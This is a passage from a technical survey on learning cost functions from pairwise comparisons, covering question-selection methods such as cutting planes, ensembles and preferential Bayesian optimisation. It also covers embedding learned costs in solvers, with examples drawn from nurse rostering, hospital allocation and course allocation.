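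Informative questions tend to be close calls, which makes the answers less reliable. In each of the four questions above, the true costs differ by only 0.5, so a nurse who follows the Bradley–Terry model gives the listed answer to any one question with probability 62%, and to all four with probability 15%. Multiplying both sides of a question by four, so that the first becomes four hours or four weekends, leaves the indifference point unchanged but raises the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%. A designer can make questions easier this way without making them less informative, as long as the larger amounts remain realistic.

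With three criteria, such as overtime, broken weekends and night shifts, the possible weights form a triangle. At each corner, one criterion has all the weight. Each question corresponds to a straight line across the triangle, along which the respondent would be indifferent between the two options, and the answer rules out all the weights on one side. For example, the line for asking whether an extra hour of overtime is worse than an extra broken weekend runs from the night-shift corner to the middle of the opposite side, so either answer removes half the triangle. If a line passes through the triangle's centre of gravity, either answer removes at least four-ninths of the area. With four criteria, the triangle becomes a pyramid and the line becomes a plane, and the same idea extends to any number of criteria.

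Zilberstein and colleagues derive a lower limit on the number of questions by counting. With d criteria, the number of sets of weights that differ from one another by more than about ε grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). Each question has three possible answers, so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q series of answers. If there are fewer series than sets of weights, at least two sets must lead to the same answers, and the program cannot distinguish them. Q must therefore be at least of order d log(1/ε).

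For six criteria and ε = 0.05, (1/ε)^(d−1) is 3.2 million. Ignoring constants, the respondent must therefore answer at least 14 questions, or 22 if they never use "too close to call". Halving ε adds only three to five questions. This minimum assumes error-free answers, so real respondents need more.

### Cutting planes and sieving

With many criteria, it is not obvious where the middle of the remaining region is or which line through it to use. Zilberstein and colleagues use the *analytic centre*, the point that minimises

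−Σ log(distance to each boundary),

where the boundaries come from the answers so far and from the rule that no weight is negative. The logarithm grows steeply near a boundary, so the centre stays well away from all of them. Before the first question it is the point where all weights are equal.

Their cutting-plane method then repeats the following steps:

1. Find the analytic centre of the weights that fit the answers so far.
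2. Find the direction through the centre in which the region appears to extend furthest.
3. Construct two outcome profiles that differ in that direction and would be equally good if the centre were the true weights.
4. Ask which is better, and remove the weights that contradict the answer by more than a tolerance δ.
5. Stop when the remaining region is small enough.

The tolerance allows for mistakes when two options are close. Without it, a single inconsistent answer could rule out every set of weights, which is why Defresne and colleagues rejected older methods of this type for their own work. Step 3 also assumes that the program can construct any profile, even one that matches no feasible solution.

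The method usually shrinks the region quickly, but it has no guaranteed limit on the number of questions and can stall when the target is precise. The researchers therefore combined it with *sieving*, which has such a limit. Sieving starts from a fine grid of profiles, scaled so that the best profile has the same proportions as the respondent's weights, so finding that profile reveals the weights. The program draws a random sample from the grid, asks enough questions to sort it, and then rules out other profiles that cannot be best. If the respondent prefers A to B, then applying the change from A to B to the current favourite must also produce a worse profile. Each round removes at least half of the grid on average. The expected number of questions is at most of order d² log²(1/ε), times a smaller logarithmic factor.

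The hybrid algorithm starts with up to 30 cutting-plane questions. If the region is still too large after that, it uses the answers to discard much of the grid before sieving starts.

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the algorithms on 20 simulated respondents with random weights on six criteria, allowing up to 250 questions each. Random questions never reached the target accuracy. For precise targets, sieving alone needed more than 100 questions, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer than either, and nearly the same number as *attribute-wise binary search*, the method of Ge and colleagues, which halves the range for one criterion's weight at a time. In theory, that method needs on the order of d log(d/ε) questions, which is close to the lower limit.

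The two differed more when the researchers added a random error of up to δ to the simulated utilities. Attribute-wise binary search deteriorated most, and the hybrid's error was 30% smaller. This may be because one wrong answer in a binary search discards the half that contains the true weight, and the search never returns to it. Sieving can also magnify errors, because one deduction may combine many answers.

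Even the hybrid was far from exact under heavy noise (δ = 0.1), where its error was below 0.35 against a target of 0.05. An error of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between the learned and true weights. Binary search is simpler and about as quick for respondents who rarely answer incorrectly, but the hybrid is the safer choice for most people. In the researchers' transplant study, the hybrid needed about 40 questions per respondent, similar to the number in the simulations.

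### Minimax regret

A single decision doesn't require precise weights. Suppose the ward must choose one of three rosters, and the first two answers in the table above have shown that w lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

| Roster | Overtime (hours) | Broken weekends | Cost if w = 0.25 | Cost if w = 0.5 | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 2 | 4.50 | 7.00 | 1.50 |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 5.75 | 6.50 | 1.25 |
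| R | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 5.50 | 2.75 |

The regret of a roster is its cost minus that of the best roster, and the last column gives its highest value for any w in the range. *Minimax regret* means choosing the roster for which this value is smallest, which is Q. Q is not the best roster for any value of w, but its regret is at most 1.25.

The program can use the same calculation to choose the next question. If the nurse compares P with Q and prefers P, w must be below 3/7. P's largest possible regret then falls to 0.29, and the ward can reasonably stop asking. It doesn't need to know whether w is 0.30 or 0.35, because P is the best roster in both cases.

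Zilberstein and colleagues point out that such a guarantee does not generally carry over to a different set of options. Next month's rosters may include two whose ranking does depend on whether w is 0.30 or 0.35. An accurate estimate of the weights remains useful when the options change, so Zilberstein and colleagues measured regret over all possible profiles when they simulated minimax regret. In that form, it needed more questions than the hybrid. Minimax regret also takes a lot of computation when a solver must find the worst case among exponentially many solutions, and respondents have to wait while the solver runs.

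### Ensembles and disputed solutions

Waiting time was a main concern for Defresne and colleagues. Earlier methods for combinatorial problems called a solver to construct each question. The *Choice Perceptron* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2018), for example, finds the best solution under the current weights, then solves a second problem to find a different solution that is also good. On hard routing problems, each step can be slow.

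Defresne and colleagues instead generated a pool of 10,000 *relaxed* solutions before the first question. Relaxed solutions may break some constraints but are still meaningful to compare. For instance, a relaxed route is a connected tour that may visit too few valuable stops. The program also keeps an *ensemble* of 25 sets of weights, which start from different random values and learn from the same answers. The 25 sets give similar costs except where the answers have not yet settled a trade-off.

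For each question, the program scores the solutions in the pool by

(1 − γ) × (average utility) + γ × (disagreement within the ensemble).

Solutions score highly if they are promising, disputed or both. At the t-th question γ is 1/t, so disagreement alone determines the scores for the first question but has a weight of only 10% by the tenth. To avoid pairing two near-identical solutions, the program divides the pool into clusters with similar features, picks two clusters at random and takes the highest-scoring solution from each. After each answer, it refits all 25 sets of weights to all the answers so far, using the logistic update from the previous section. After the last question, a solver minimises the cost given by the average weights, subject to all the original constraints.

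The experiments used two problems. In the first, the program configured a PC from seven types of component, with price as a further criterion. The second was *prize-collecting* routing, in which a vehicle may skip stops but incurs a penalty for each stop it skips. Each road had four properties, such as duration and fuel use, and the total penalty was a fifth criterion. The program learned from 50 routing instances and then solved ten new ones. For each of the two problems, 20 simulated respondents answered 100 questions each.

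The researchers varied the questions and the training rule separately, so their results show what each contributed. They express regret as a percentage of the best achievable utility, and count a respondent as satisfied if the respondent is indifferent between the chosen solution and their true optimum.

| Questions | Training | Routing regret (10 stops) | Satisfied | PC regret | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
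| Choice Perceptron | Preference perceptron | 2.7% | 75% | 6.6% | 55% |
| Choice Perceptron | Logistic, refitted | 1.4% | 100% | 8.6% | 50% |
| Ensemble and pool | Preference perceptron | 1.1% | 100% | 7.7% | 45% |
| Ensemble and pool | Logistic, refitted | 0.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 80% |

On routing, each change helped on its own, and combining them helped most. Combining them also reduced the number of questions needed to bring average regret below 10% from 66 to 20. On PC configuration, each change alone slightly increased the final regret, but the two together reduced it. The combined method needed 50 questions to get below 10% there, about the same as the Choice Perceptron's 51.

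The pool made selecting a question much faster. For routes with 20 stops, it took 0.004 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the Choice Perceptron. With 100 stops, it took 0.05 seconds, while the Choice Perceptron exceeded its limit of 300 seconds. Generating the pool for the 100-stop problems took less than 20 minutes, before any respondent was involved. When the Choice Perceptron also used a pool on the 20-stop problems, its regret was 2.9%, compared with 1.4% for the new method. The new method's better solutions therefore come from its selection and training rules.

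Clustering was essential on the routing problems. Without it, 98.3% of the questions paired two solutions that would have been in the same cluster, regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, and only 40% of respondents were satisfied. "Too close to call" answers rose from 0.7% to 8.0%, which is too small a change to explain the worse results. They probably occurred because pairs of similar solutions test only a few of the trade-offs.

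In the PC configuration tests, which did not use clusters, choosing solutions only for their disagreement led to a regret of 8.0%. Choosing them only for their average utility gave 2.7%, close to the combined score's 2.2%. This supports Brochu and colleagues' view that questions about poor solutions waste the respondent's time. A pool of fully feasible PCs lowered regret only slightly, to 1.9%, and took about 30 times longer to generate.

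These respondents suited the winning method. Their answers came from a Bradley–Terry model, extended to allow indifference, and their true costs were weighted sums, which is exactly what the logistic rule assumes. The routing respondents also had similar tastes, because their five true weights were drawn from a distribution that puts each close to 0.2, and the ensemble starts from weights that are equal on average. People with sharply different priorities would be a harder test.

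A related method has been tried on people. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, learned which explanations people find easiest to follow when a program solves a Sudoku one cell at a time. An explanation might use few facts but several rules, or many facts and a single rule. The researchers noticed that the second option in the Choice Perceptron's questions was often worse than the first in every respect. Their method, MACHOP, requires the second option to be better on at least one criterion. It also favours differences on criteria that seem important or that few questions have tested. The score for criterion i is

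qᵢ + 2√(log n / Nᵢ),

where n is the number of questions so far, Nᵢ is the number in which the two options differed on that criterion, and qᵢ is the share of those in which the respondent chose the option that was better on it. The second term is large for a neglected criterion and shrinks as questions about it accumulate.

With simulated respondents, MACHOP reduced regret by about 80% compared with the Choice Perceptron. Part of this reduction came from a better way of putting the criteria on a common scale. The researchers then asked 30 people to answer up to 50 questions chosen by each method. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, the participants compared the explanations each method had learned to produce with the shortest available explanations.

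After ten questions, people still preferred the shortest explanations to those of either method. After 30, they chose MACHOP's explanation over the shortest one 71% of the time, and the Choice Perceptron's 45% of the time. After 50, the figures were 73% and 39%. No participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's after 30 or 50 questions. This is good evidence that how a program chooses questions matters for real people, although Sudoku explanations are much smaller than rosters, and each participant judged around 400 pairs in total.

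Pairing a promising option with an uncertain one also works when a neural network supplies the scores. Lin, Dai and colleagues used this approach in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) to find good instructions for a language model. Their first option is the one the network scores highest. They pick the second by its score plus a bonus for differing from the first option and from earlier comparisons. Across 30 tasks with simulated preferences, this found better instructions than random choice and two other adaptive methods. One of those adaptive methods needed ten networks to estimate uncertainty, while theirs needed one.

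### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

An ensemble gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty left after the answers. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* calculates this uncertainty from a probability model, usually a Gaussian process. Before any questions are asked, the model spreads probability over a wide range of cost functions. The answers make some of these functions more probable, and the updated distribution is called the *posterior*. It gives every solution an average cost and an uncertainty.

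If respondents reported costs directly, with normally distributed errors, the posterior would have an exact formula. But a comparison shows only which cost is lower, so the program has to approximate the posterior with another Gaussian process. An *acquisition rule* then scores each possible question.

One such rule is the *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO. In terms of cost, it chooses the pair for which the expected value of the lower cost,

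E[min(c(A), c(B))],

is smallest. Suppose roster A is the current favourite and almost certainly costs 5. Roster B has an average cost of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while roster C has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected lower cost is about 5.00 for A and B, because B is very unlikely to beat A. For A and C it is 4.60, because C has a 31% chance of being better and could be better by a lot. The rule therefore asks about A and C, although C looks worse than B on average.

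EUBO scores a question as if the respondent were certain to identify the better roster. The *knowledge gradient* allows for mistakes. For each possible answer, it works out how the average cost of each roster would change and finds the lowest. It then averages these lowest costs, weighted by how likely each answer is, and chooses the question with the lowest result.

Researchers had relied on approximations of this rule, because the posterior after one more comparison is not a normal distribution. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula. Under Thurstone's model, "the respondent prefers A" means the same as "c(B) − c(A) plus a normal random error is positive". Conditioning one normal variable on another being positive gives a known distribution with a simple average. If m(x) is the current average cost of solution x and the error has a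 standard deviation of 1, the average cost after the answer is

m(x) + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov(c(x), c(B) − c(A)) / s,

where s² = Var(c(B) − c(A)) + 1, τ = (m(B) − m(A)) / s, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The covariance carries the answer over to other solutions. If x tends to be cheap when A is cheap relative to B, then a win for A lowers the estimate for x.

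In the example, a comparison of A with C has a 33% chance of going to C. C's average cost would then fall from 6 to 4.03, and C would become the favourite. Otherwise A remains the favourite with a cost of 5. If A and C are the only options, the expected cost of the final choice is

0.33 × 4.03 + 0.67 × 5 = 4.68,

slightly higher than EUBO's 4.60 because the respondent may pick the wrong roster.

Wu and Gardner tested the exact rule on six mathematical functions with two to seven variables. The program asked four random questions per variable and then 100 chosen ones. The researchers set the noise so that simulated respondents would misorder 10% or 30% of pairs among the best 1% of solutions. At the lower noise level, the knowledge gradient found better solutions than EUBO and two other rules on five of the six functions. It was also strong at the higher level. However, a standard rule designed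 for numerical measurements rather than comparisons was competitive with both the knowledge gradient and EUBO.

In a separate noise-free test on the Levy function, EUBO did slightly better than the knowledge gradient, with a final gap to the optimum of 0.0182 against 0.0191. EUBO selected pairs very close to the estimated optimum. The knowledge gradient was calculated as if the answers were noisy, which made such close pairs appear uninformative, so its comparisons were more spread out. The knowledge gradient's advantage therefore depends on a reasonable estimate of how reliable the respondent is, which repeated questions can provide. Returning to the region around the estimated optimum also helps to catch errors in the learned cost, as a later section explains.

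*GLISp*, which Bemporad and Piga introduced in 2021, does a similar job without a probability model. It represents the cost as a sum of *radial basis functions*, each of which depends only on the distance from one of the solutions tried so far:

c(x) = β₁ρ(‖x − x₁‖) + β₂ρ(‖x − x₂‖) + …

The function ρ has a fixed shape, such as a bump that decreases with distance, and training sets the coefficients β. Training uses the same margin and slack constraints as the hinge loss. These are linear in β, so a standard quadratic programming solver finds the best coefficients.

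GLISp begins with random solutions. It then repeatedly proposes a new one that has a low estimated cost or is far from those already tried, and the respondent compares it with the current favourite. The final recommendation is either the best solution tried or the one with the lowest estimated cost.

This suits problems such as tuning a controller, where a person can try two settings and say which felt better. *C-GLISp* (2021) handles constraints that nobody can write down. After each trial, the person also reports whether the setting worked and whether it was satisfactory, and the method learns a separate function for each answer. *GLISp-r* (2022) adds a convergence guarantee. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) adds physical measurements to the person's judgements. On test functions and a vehicle suspension problem, it reached good settings with fewer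 questions than the original method.

### Following comparisons without fitting a cost

Some methods do not estimate a cost function at all. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, describe a particularly simple one. From the current settings x, the program takes a small step δ in a random direction u and asks whether the result is better or worse. It then updates the settings by

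x ← x ± η (d/δ) u,

where η sets the step size and d is the number of settings. The sign is plus if the trial was better and minus if it was worse. A single answer may point the wrong way, but over many answers the steps tend to go downhill.

Near the optimum, the answers "better" and "worse" become about equally common, so the steps, which stay the same length, cancel out and progress slows. Wang and colleagues prove that the average slope of the cost along the path falls in proportion to 1/√T after T questions, down to a floor that depends on the noise. Their experiment used a simulated controller with a single adjustable setting, so it provides little evidence about problems with many settings.

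Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, argue that a numerical cost can be an artificial addition, because many cost functions fit the same comparisons. Their method instead uses the surface of points that the person finds exactly as good as the current one. It searches for d − 1 directions along this surface, then moves towards better solutions in the direction at right angles to all of them, which is the quickest way off the surface.

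Finding this direction to accuracy ε takes on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons, about as many as learning all the weights of a linear cost. But the direction describes the preferences only near one point, so the program has to find a new one after each move. For convex preferences that also meet some regularity conditions, the whole search takes on the order of dD²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here D is the initial distance from the optimum, and ε is now the permitted distance between the optimum and the final surface of equally good points. With six variables and ε equal to a tenth of D, that is 600 comparisons before any constants, which is too many for most people. The analysis also assumes that every answer is correct. If each answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, repeating each question several times can make errors rare, but this requires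 even more questions.

Assuming a weighted sum therefore greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but only if a weighted sum describes the preferences reasonably well. Direct methods make weaker assumptions and avoid errors caused by a badly chosen form of cost function. They are better suited to settings that can change by small amounts, such as suspension stiffness, than to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone works a particular shift.

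A reusable cost function is most useful when the same preferences apply to many problems. Suppose learning a ward's weights takes 40 questions, while finding one good roster takes 15 but has to start from scratch each month. Learning the weights takes fewer questions in total from the third month onwards, and the weights still apply when a nurse leaves or a staffing rule changes. The shorter search is enough for a suspension that one driver tunes once. Minimax regret is a sensible compromise for a single decision with many criteria, because the planner answers only questions about trade-offs that could change the choice, and can keep the answers in case the problem comes up again.

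## Using the learned cost inside a solver or search

The learned cost replaces a hand-written objective. Which solvers can minimise it depends on its form and on whether the problem contains yes-or-no decisions.

### Matching the cost to the solver

The table assumes that the constraints are linear, as they are in many scheduling and allocation problems.

| Learned cost | Continuous decisions only | Some yes-or-no decisions |
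|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | Linear program | Mixed-integer linear program |
| Convex quadratic | Quadratic program | Mixed-integer quadratic program |
| ReLU network | Mixed-integer linear program | Mixed-integer linear program |
| Other functions | Gradient descent | Local or evolutionary search |

For every row except the last, standard solvers can prove how far a solution is from the lowest possible learned cost, although a mixed-integer solver may need a very long time. The proof applies only to the learned cost, not to the respondent's true cost. Foschini and colleagues note that solvers often do not support non-linear functions, which is why most work on learning preferences for combinatorial problems uses weighted sums.

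A weighted sum of features is linear in the decisions only if each feature is, and some features need extra variables to make them linear. For example, a nurse has a broken weekend if they work exactly one of its two days. Let s be 1 if the nurse works on Saturday and 0 otherwise, and define u the same way for Sunday. The planner can add a variable b with b ≥ s − u and b ≥ u − s. If broken weekends have a positive weight, minimising the cost sets b to 1 for a broken weekend and 0 otherwise. But a few noisy answers can produce a negative weight, and the solver would then set b to its highest allowed value for every weekend. Adding b ≤ s + u and b ≤ 2 − s − u keeps b correct whatever the sign of the weight.

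For functions in the last row, gradient descent uses the same slope calculations as training, but adjusts the solution instead of the network's weights. It can stop in a local minimum, so it is usually run from several starting points. With a roster, a local search can swap two nurses' shifts and keep the swap if it follows the rules and lowers the learned cost. Neither method can show how much better the best solution would be.

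### Encoding a network as an integer program

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, which gives a number t, and outputs t if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Since this rule has only two straight pieces, a binary variable can choose between them. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, gives the standard encoding. If t always lies between L and U, and y is the unit's output, the solver needs four inequalities and one variable a that equals 0 or 1:

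y ≥ t
y ≥ 0
y ≤ t − L(1 − a)
y ≤ U a

If a = 1, the first and third inequalities force y to equal t. If a = 0, the second and fourth force y to equal 0. The learned cost is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs, so a mixed-integer linear solver can minimise it exactly. A unit whose input can never change sign needs no binary variable, because its output is always t or always 0.

The difficulty is that solvers calculate lower bounds by temporarily allowing a to be a fraction. Suppose L = −3, U = 5 and t = 0, so the true output is 0. With a = 3/8, the inequalities allow any y up to 1.875. If the cost falls as y rises, the solver's lower bound can be too low by 1.875 times the weight on y. The solver then has to consider a = 0 and a = 1 separately, and it may have to do so for many units.

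Run time typically grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, according to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026). Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that depth makes the problem harder, because the coefficients L and U grow exponentially with the number of layers. A shallow network is therefore likely to be easier to minimise than a deep one with the same number of units.

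Tsay trained networks to imitate Himmelblau's function, a test function of only two variables, and minimised them with the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi took about 4 seconds with 50 units in two layers and 244 seconds with 75 units in three. With 125 units in five layers, it exceeded the 30-minute limit. Adding a penalty on the width of the ranges from L to U during training cut the time for the largest network to 0.23 seconds. Across three test functions, a penalty of that strength raised the prediction error of the five-layer networks by 75% on average, but a penalty one-tenth as strong reduced the error.

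These networks learned from 100,000 samples. A few hundred comparisons are rarely enough data for a network with more than a few dozen units, so encoding a preference network can be practical, although a roster also adds many binary variables.

Input-convex networks avoid the extra binary variables. The weights on their hidden units' outputs are never negative, so minimising the cost pushes each y down to the larger of t and 0, and the first two inequalities are enough. *ICNN-enhanced 2SP* (2025) uses such networks for this reason in planning problems where some decisions are made only after uncertain events have happened.

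In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) required, among other things, that their model of students' preferences have a compact encoding as an integer program. They built on Course Match, which business schools including Wharton use to assign courses. Students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add adjustments for pairs of courses, but students in an earlier laboratory experiment entered values for only half of the 25 courses. The new method trains one neural network per student on these values, asks the student to compare whole schedules, and retrains the network on the answers. A solver then finds the schedule with the highest predicted utility among those the student is allowed to take and can afford with a budget of virtual money.

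The researchers tested this on 100 simulated students, whose reporting mistakes matched those in the laboratory experiment. They measured utility as a percentage of the average that Course Match would achieve if it knew everyone's full preferences. Ten comparisons per student raised average utility from 79.3% to 87.6%, and the worst-off student's from 41.5% to 52.2%. Ten randomly chosen comparisons raised the average only to 79.9%. Computing an allocation took 7 minutes, compared with 24 for Course Match, although the new method normally has to compute two. The simulated students answered every comparison correctly in these tests, but the researchers report that the gains remained high when many answers were wrong.

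### Hard constraints and known costs

The course allocation method keeps timetable rules, prerequisites and budgets out of the networks. This is good practice for any rule that a solution must obey, because a learned cost can only discourage violations. Suppose a ward's learned cost adds 5 for each breach of the rule on minimum rest and 0.5 for each hour of overtime. The solver will break the rule whenever doing so saves more than ten hours of overtime. If the rule is a constraint instead, no error in the learned cost can produce a roster that breaks it. The hospital can also change the rule without collecting new preferences.

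Some written rules are soft constraints in practice. If head nurses regularly break a rule when a colleague is ill, breaches of it should be a feature in the cost, so that comparisons can show how much each breach matters.

Known costs cause a different problem. A planner who knows what each roster costs in wages may want to minimise

wages + k·c(x),

where c is the learned cost and k is the amount of money that one unit of it is worth. Suppose roster P costs £40,000 in wages and has a learned cost of 3, while roster Q costs £40,300 and has a learned cost of 1. Q is better if k is more than £150. If the respondents never saw the wages, their answers contain no information about k. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of learned cost reflects how consistently people answer, so there is no reason for k to be 1 or any other particular number.

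Transforming the learned cost in a way that preserves its order doesn't change the best solution when the solver minimises that cost alone, but it can when the planner adds wages to it. For example, squaring the learned costs of P and Q keeps their order but widens the gap from 2 to 8, which lowers the threshold for k from £150 to £37.50.

The simplest remedy is to include wages in the comparisons. If the fitted weights are 0.5 for an hour of overtime and 0.25 for £100 of wages, an hour of overtime is as bad as an extra £200 in wages. Because the learned cost then includes wages, adding them separately would count them twice. Alternatively, the planner can minimise the learned cost subject to a limit on wages, such as 2% above the lowest possible bill. A budget is often easier to set than an exchange rate between wages and the learned cost, and the planner can compare the rosters that different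 budgets produce.

Huang and colleagues had a third option, because their experiments measured the same quantity that their expert compared. They kept the hidden layers that the network had learned from comparisons and trained a new final layer on measured values, which supplied the scale. This method does not work for fairness or looks, because nobody can measure their true value.

### The hospital allocation experiment

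Masti and colleagues give the most complete example of replacing an existing optimisation model's objective with a learned cost. The model assigns COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. It has 207 variables for the number of patients sent from each county to each facility, and nine yes-or-no variables for opening temporary facilities. The constraints require every patient to have a place and no facility to exceed its capacity. The ordinary objective is the travel cost plus a fixed cost per temporary facility opened.

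The researchers simulated preferences with a formula that applies the Rosenbrock function to the five summary figures described earlier. The context, a number between 0 and 1, shifts these figures slightly. The constraints fix one of them, total demand served, so it is the same for every feasible plan. The simulated respondent prefers the plan with the lower *composite cost*, which is the Rosenbrock value plus the ordinary cost. The researchers do not explain why the two should have equal weight. If the ordinary cost were in cents instead of dollars, it would count 100 times as much.

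The network learned from 448, 896 or 1,344 pairs spread over 26 contexts, and the researchers reversed up to 30% of the answers at random. For each of 52 contexts, they used the solver SCIP to minimise the learned quadratic cost under the original constraints. They counted a win if this plan had a lower composite cost than the plan that minimised the ordinary cost alone. The table shows the average number of wins out of 52 over seven runs.

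| Pairs | No answers reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 18.7 |
| 896 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 39.6 |
| 1,344 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 |

When the answers were mostly correct, the learned cost nearly always outperformed the objective it replaced. But it did worse in most contexts when it was learned from the fewest pairs with 30% of answers reversed, so a poorly learned cost can be worse than the original objective.

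The test is easy, however, because the competing plan ignored the Rosenbrock term completely, while the network had learned from comparisons that included it. Beating that plan shows that the network learned something about the preferences, but not that its plans were close to the best available. The researchers knew the composite cost exactly, so they could have compared each plan with the best one in the original pool, or with the result of a search that minimised the composite cost directly. The test also counts every win equally, however small the improvement.

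The paper's plots show that the ordinary cost rose, although its conclusion says the gain in fairness came "without compromising nominal efficiency". The rise was unavoidable because the plan used for comparison has the lowest ordinary cost of any feasible plan. It was smaller and steadier with 1,344 correct pairs than with 448 pairs of which 10% were reversed. A lower composite cost means only that the improvement in the Rosenbrock value outweighed this rise under the composite's weighting of the two.

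The learned cost also did not always win more often with more data or fewer reversed answers. With 1,344 pairs, it won more often when 30% of answers were reversed than when 20% were. With 20% reversed, average wins fell from 47.4 with 896 pairs to 41.4 with 1,344. Chance could explain both results, since a single run that failed in every context would lower an average by 7.4 wins. The 52 contexts are also closely spaced points on one scale, so they are not independent tests.

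### Directions the learned cost cannot see

As mentioned earlier, compressing the plans to 30 dimensions leaves 186 directions in which a plan can change without affecting its learned cost. This follows from the formula for the converted cost,

H_x = W H_y Wᵀ and q_x = W q_y − H_x μ,

where W is a matrix with 216 rows and 30 columns. Take any change v to the plan for which Wᵀv = 0. Then

H_x v = W H_y (Wᵀv) = 0, and
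q_xᵀv = q_yᵀ(Wᵀv) − μᵀH_x v = 0.

If Wᵀv = 0, adding v to x changes neither the quadratic nor the linear part of the cost, so c(x + v) = c(x). This condition consists of 30 equations in 216 unknowns, so the learned cost is flat along at least 216 − 30 = 186 independent directions. There may be more, because the network can also learn a cost that is flat along some of the 30 directions it uses.

The constraints rule out some of these changes. If the choice of temporary facilities stays fixed, 207 patient counts can vary, subject to the 30 equations and nine more that fix each county's total. At least 168 independent directions still leave the learned cost unchanged, although capacity limits and the ban on negative counts restrict how far the solver can move along them.

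Suppose ten patients from county A go to nearby hospital 1, and ten from county B go to nearby hospital 2. If the two groups swap hospitals, the load on each hospital stays the same but all 20 patients travel further. If plans in the pool rarely differed in this way, the learned cost may be almost the same before and after the swap, so the solver could choose the plan with longer journeys. The ordinary objective, which the learned cost replaced, would have ruled that plan out.

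One way to combine the learned cost with an ordinary cost is to solve the problem twice. The first run finds the lowest learned cost, and the second minimises the ordinary cost among plans whose learned cost is within a small tolerance of that minimum. The ordinary cost then decides between plans that the comparisons did not clearly separate, and the planner does not need a weight for trading one cost against the other.

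### Learning once or alternating

Masti and colleagues collected all the comparisons before solving anything. Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, did the same for machine-learning programs that balance accuracy against energy use and return a set of models with different balances. The program is first run with a few random settings. The user compares the resulting sets in pairs, and a utility function is fitted to these comparisons. A standard tool then searches for the settings with the highest learned utility. This gave much better results than optimising a standard quality measure that did not suit the user, and about the same results as optimising one that did.

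Learning the cost function once lets the respondent answer everything in one session and lets the planner inspect the function before anyone uses it. The same function can then be used for many problems. However, as Giovanelli and colleagues acknowledge, it may generalise poorly to solutions very different from the initial sample, and a good optimiser may well find such solutions.

The alternative is to question the respondent during the search about the solutions being found. The questions then cover the solutions where accuracy matters most, but the respondent has to be available throughout. There may also be long waits for results when each solution is an experiment, such as a trial of a new website design, as in Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*.

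That paper's method reduces the waiting by learning two functions separately. One predicts a design's outcomes, and the other gives the decision-maker's utility for those outcomes. The decision-maker can therefore compare predicted outcomes in a quick session between rounds of experiments. Asking the decision-maker only once, after the first round, is a special case.

The predictions also help keep the questions realistic. The method draws a plausible version of the function that predicts outcomes, and asks only about outcomes that are achievable under it. If it relied only on a designer's range for each outcome, many of its questions might be wasted on impossible combinations, such as a material that is both extremely light and extremely strong. In simulations that included vehicle design, methods of this kind clearly outperformed both direct comparison of finished designs and a search for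 every reasonable trade-off.

Solving a roster or route problem takes seconds or minutes, so the planner can alternate between learning the cost function and solving the problem. The planner learns a cost function from a varied pool of solutions, solves the problem with it, and asks the respondent to compare the solver's answer with the best solutions in the pool. If the respondent rejects the solver's answer, the planner adds those comparisons to the training data and repeats the process.

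### Interactive evolutionary search

Evolutionary search suits alternating between searching and asking for preferences because it always has current solutions to ask about. It keeps a population of solutions, combines and randomly alters them to produce new ones, and selects which survive into the next generation. When a problem has several objectives, the usual aim is to find solutions that no other solution *dominates*. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With many objectives there can be a huge number of non-dominated solutions, but the decision-maker wants only one.

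Li and colleagues added preference learning to three such algorithms. The search first runs for a while without preferences, because comparisons between poor early solutions are of little use. Then, every ten generations, the decision-maker compares all 45 pairs from a set of ten solutions. A neural network with one hidden layer learns a utility function from these comparisons, and the search uses that function until the next round of comparisons.

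NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, first ranks solutions by dominance, then normally chooses between those of equal rank by favouring those with few close neighbours. In the version based on NSGA-II, Li and colleagues replaced this second step with the learned utility. Even if the learned utility wrongly scores a higher cost as an improvement, it cannot make a dominated solution outrank the one that dominates it. In the other two versions, the learned utility shifts the search towards the solutions it ranks highest.

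The tests covered 48 mathematical problems with three to ten objectives, with 31 runs each. The simulated decision-maker judged a solution by its worst objective after weighting, with either equal weights or weights that favoured one objective. Success meant that at least one solution in the final population was close to the decision-maker's ideal. All three versions beat four earlier interactive methods in most comparisons, and the NSGA-II version was the best. Two of the earlier methods were competitive when there were few objectives.

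Part of the advantage probably came from the network. In a separate test, it and two other models learned from 50 random comparisons and then ranked other solutions. They were scored on how well they ranked the top 20, where 1 is perfect. The network did slightly better than the next-best model, scoring 0.998 against 0.984 with two objectives and 0.934 against 0.929 with ten.

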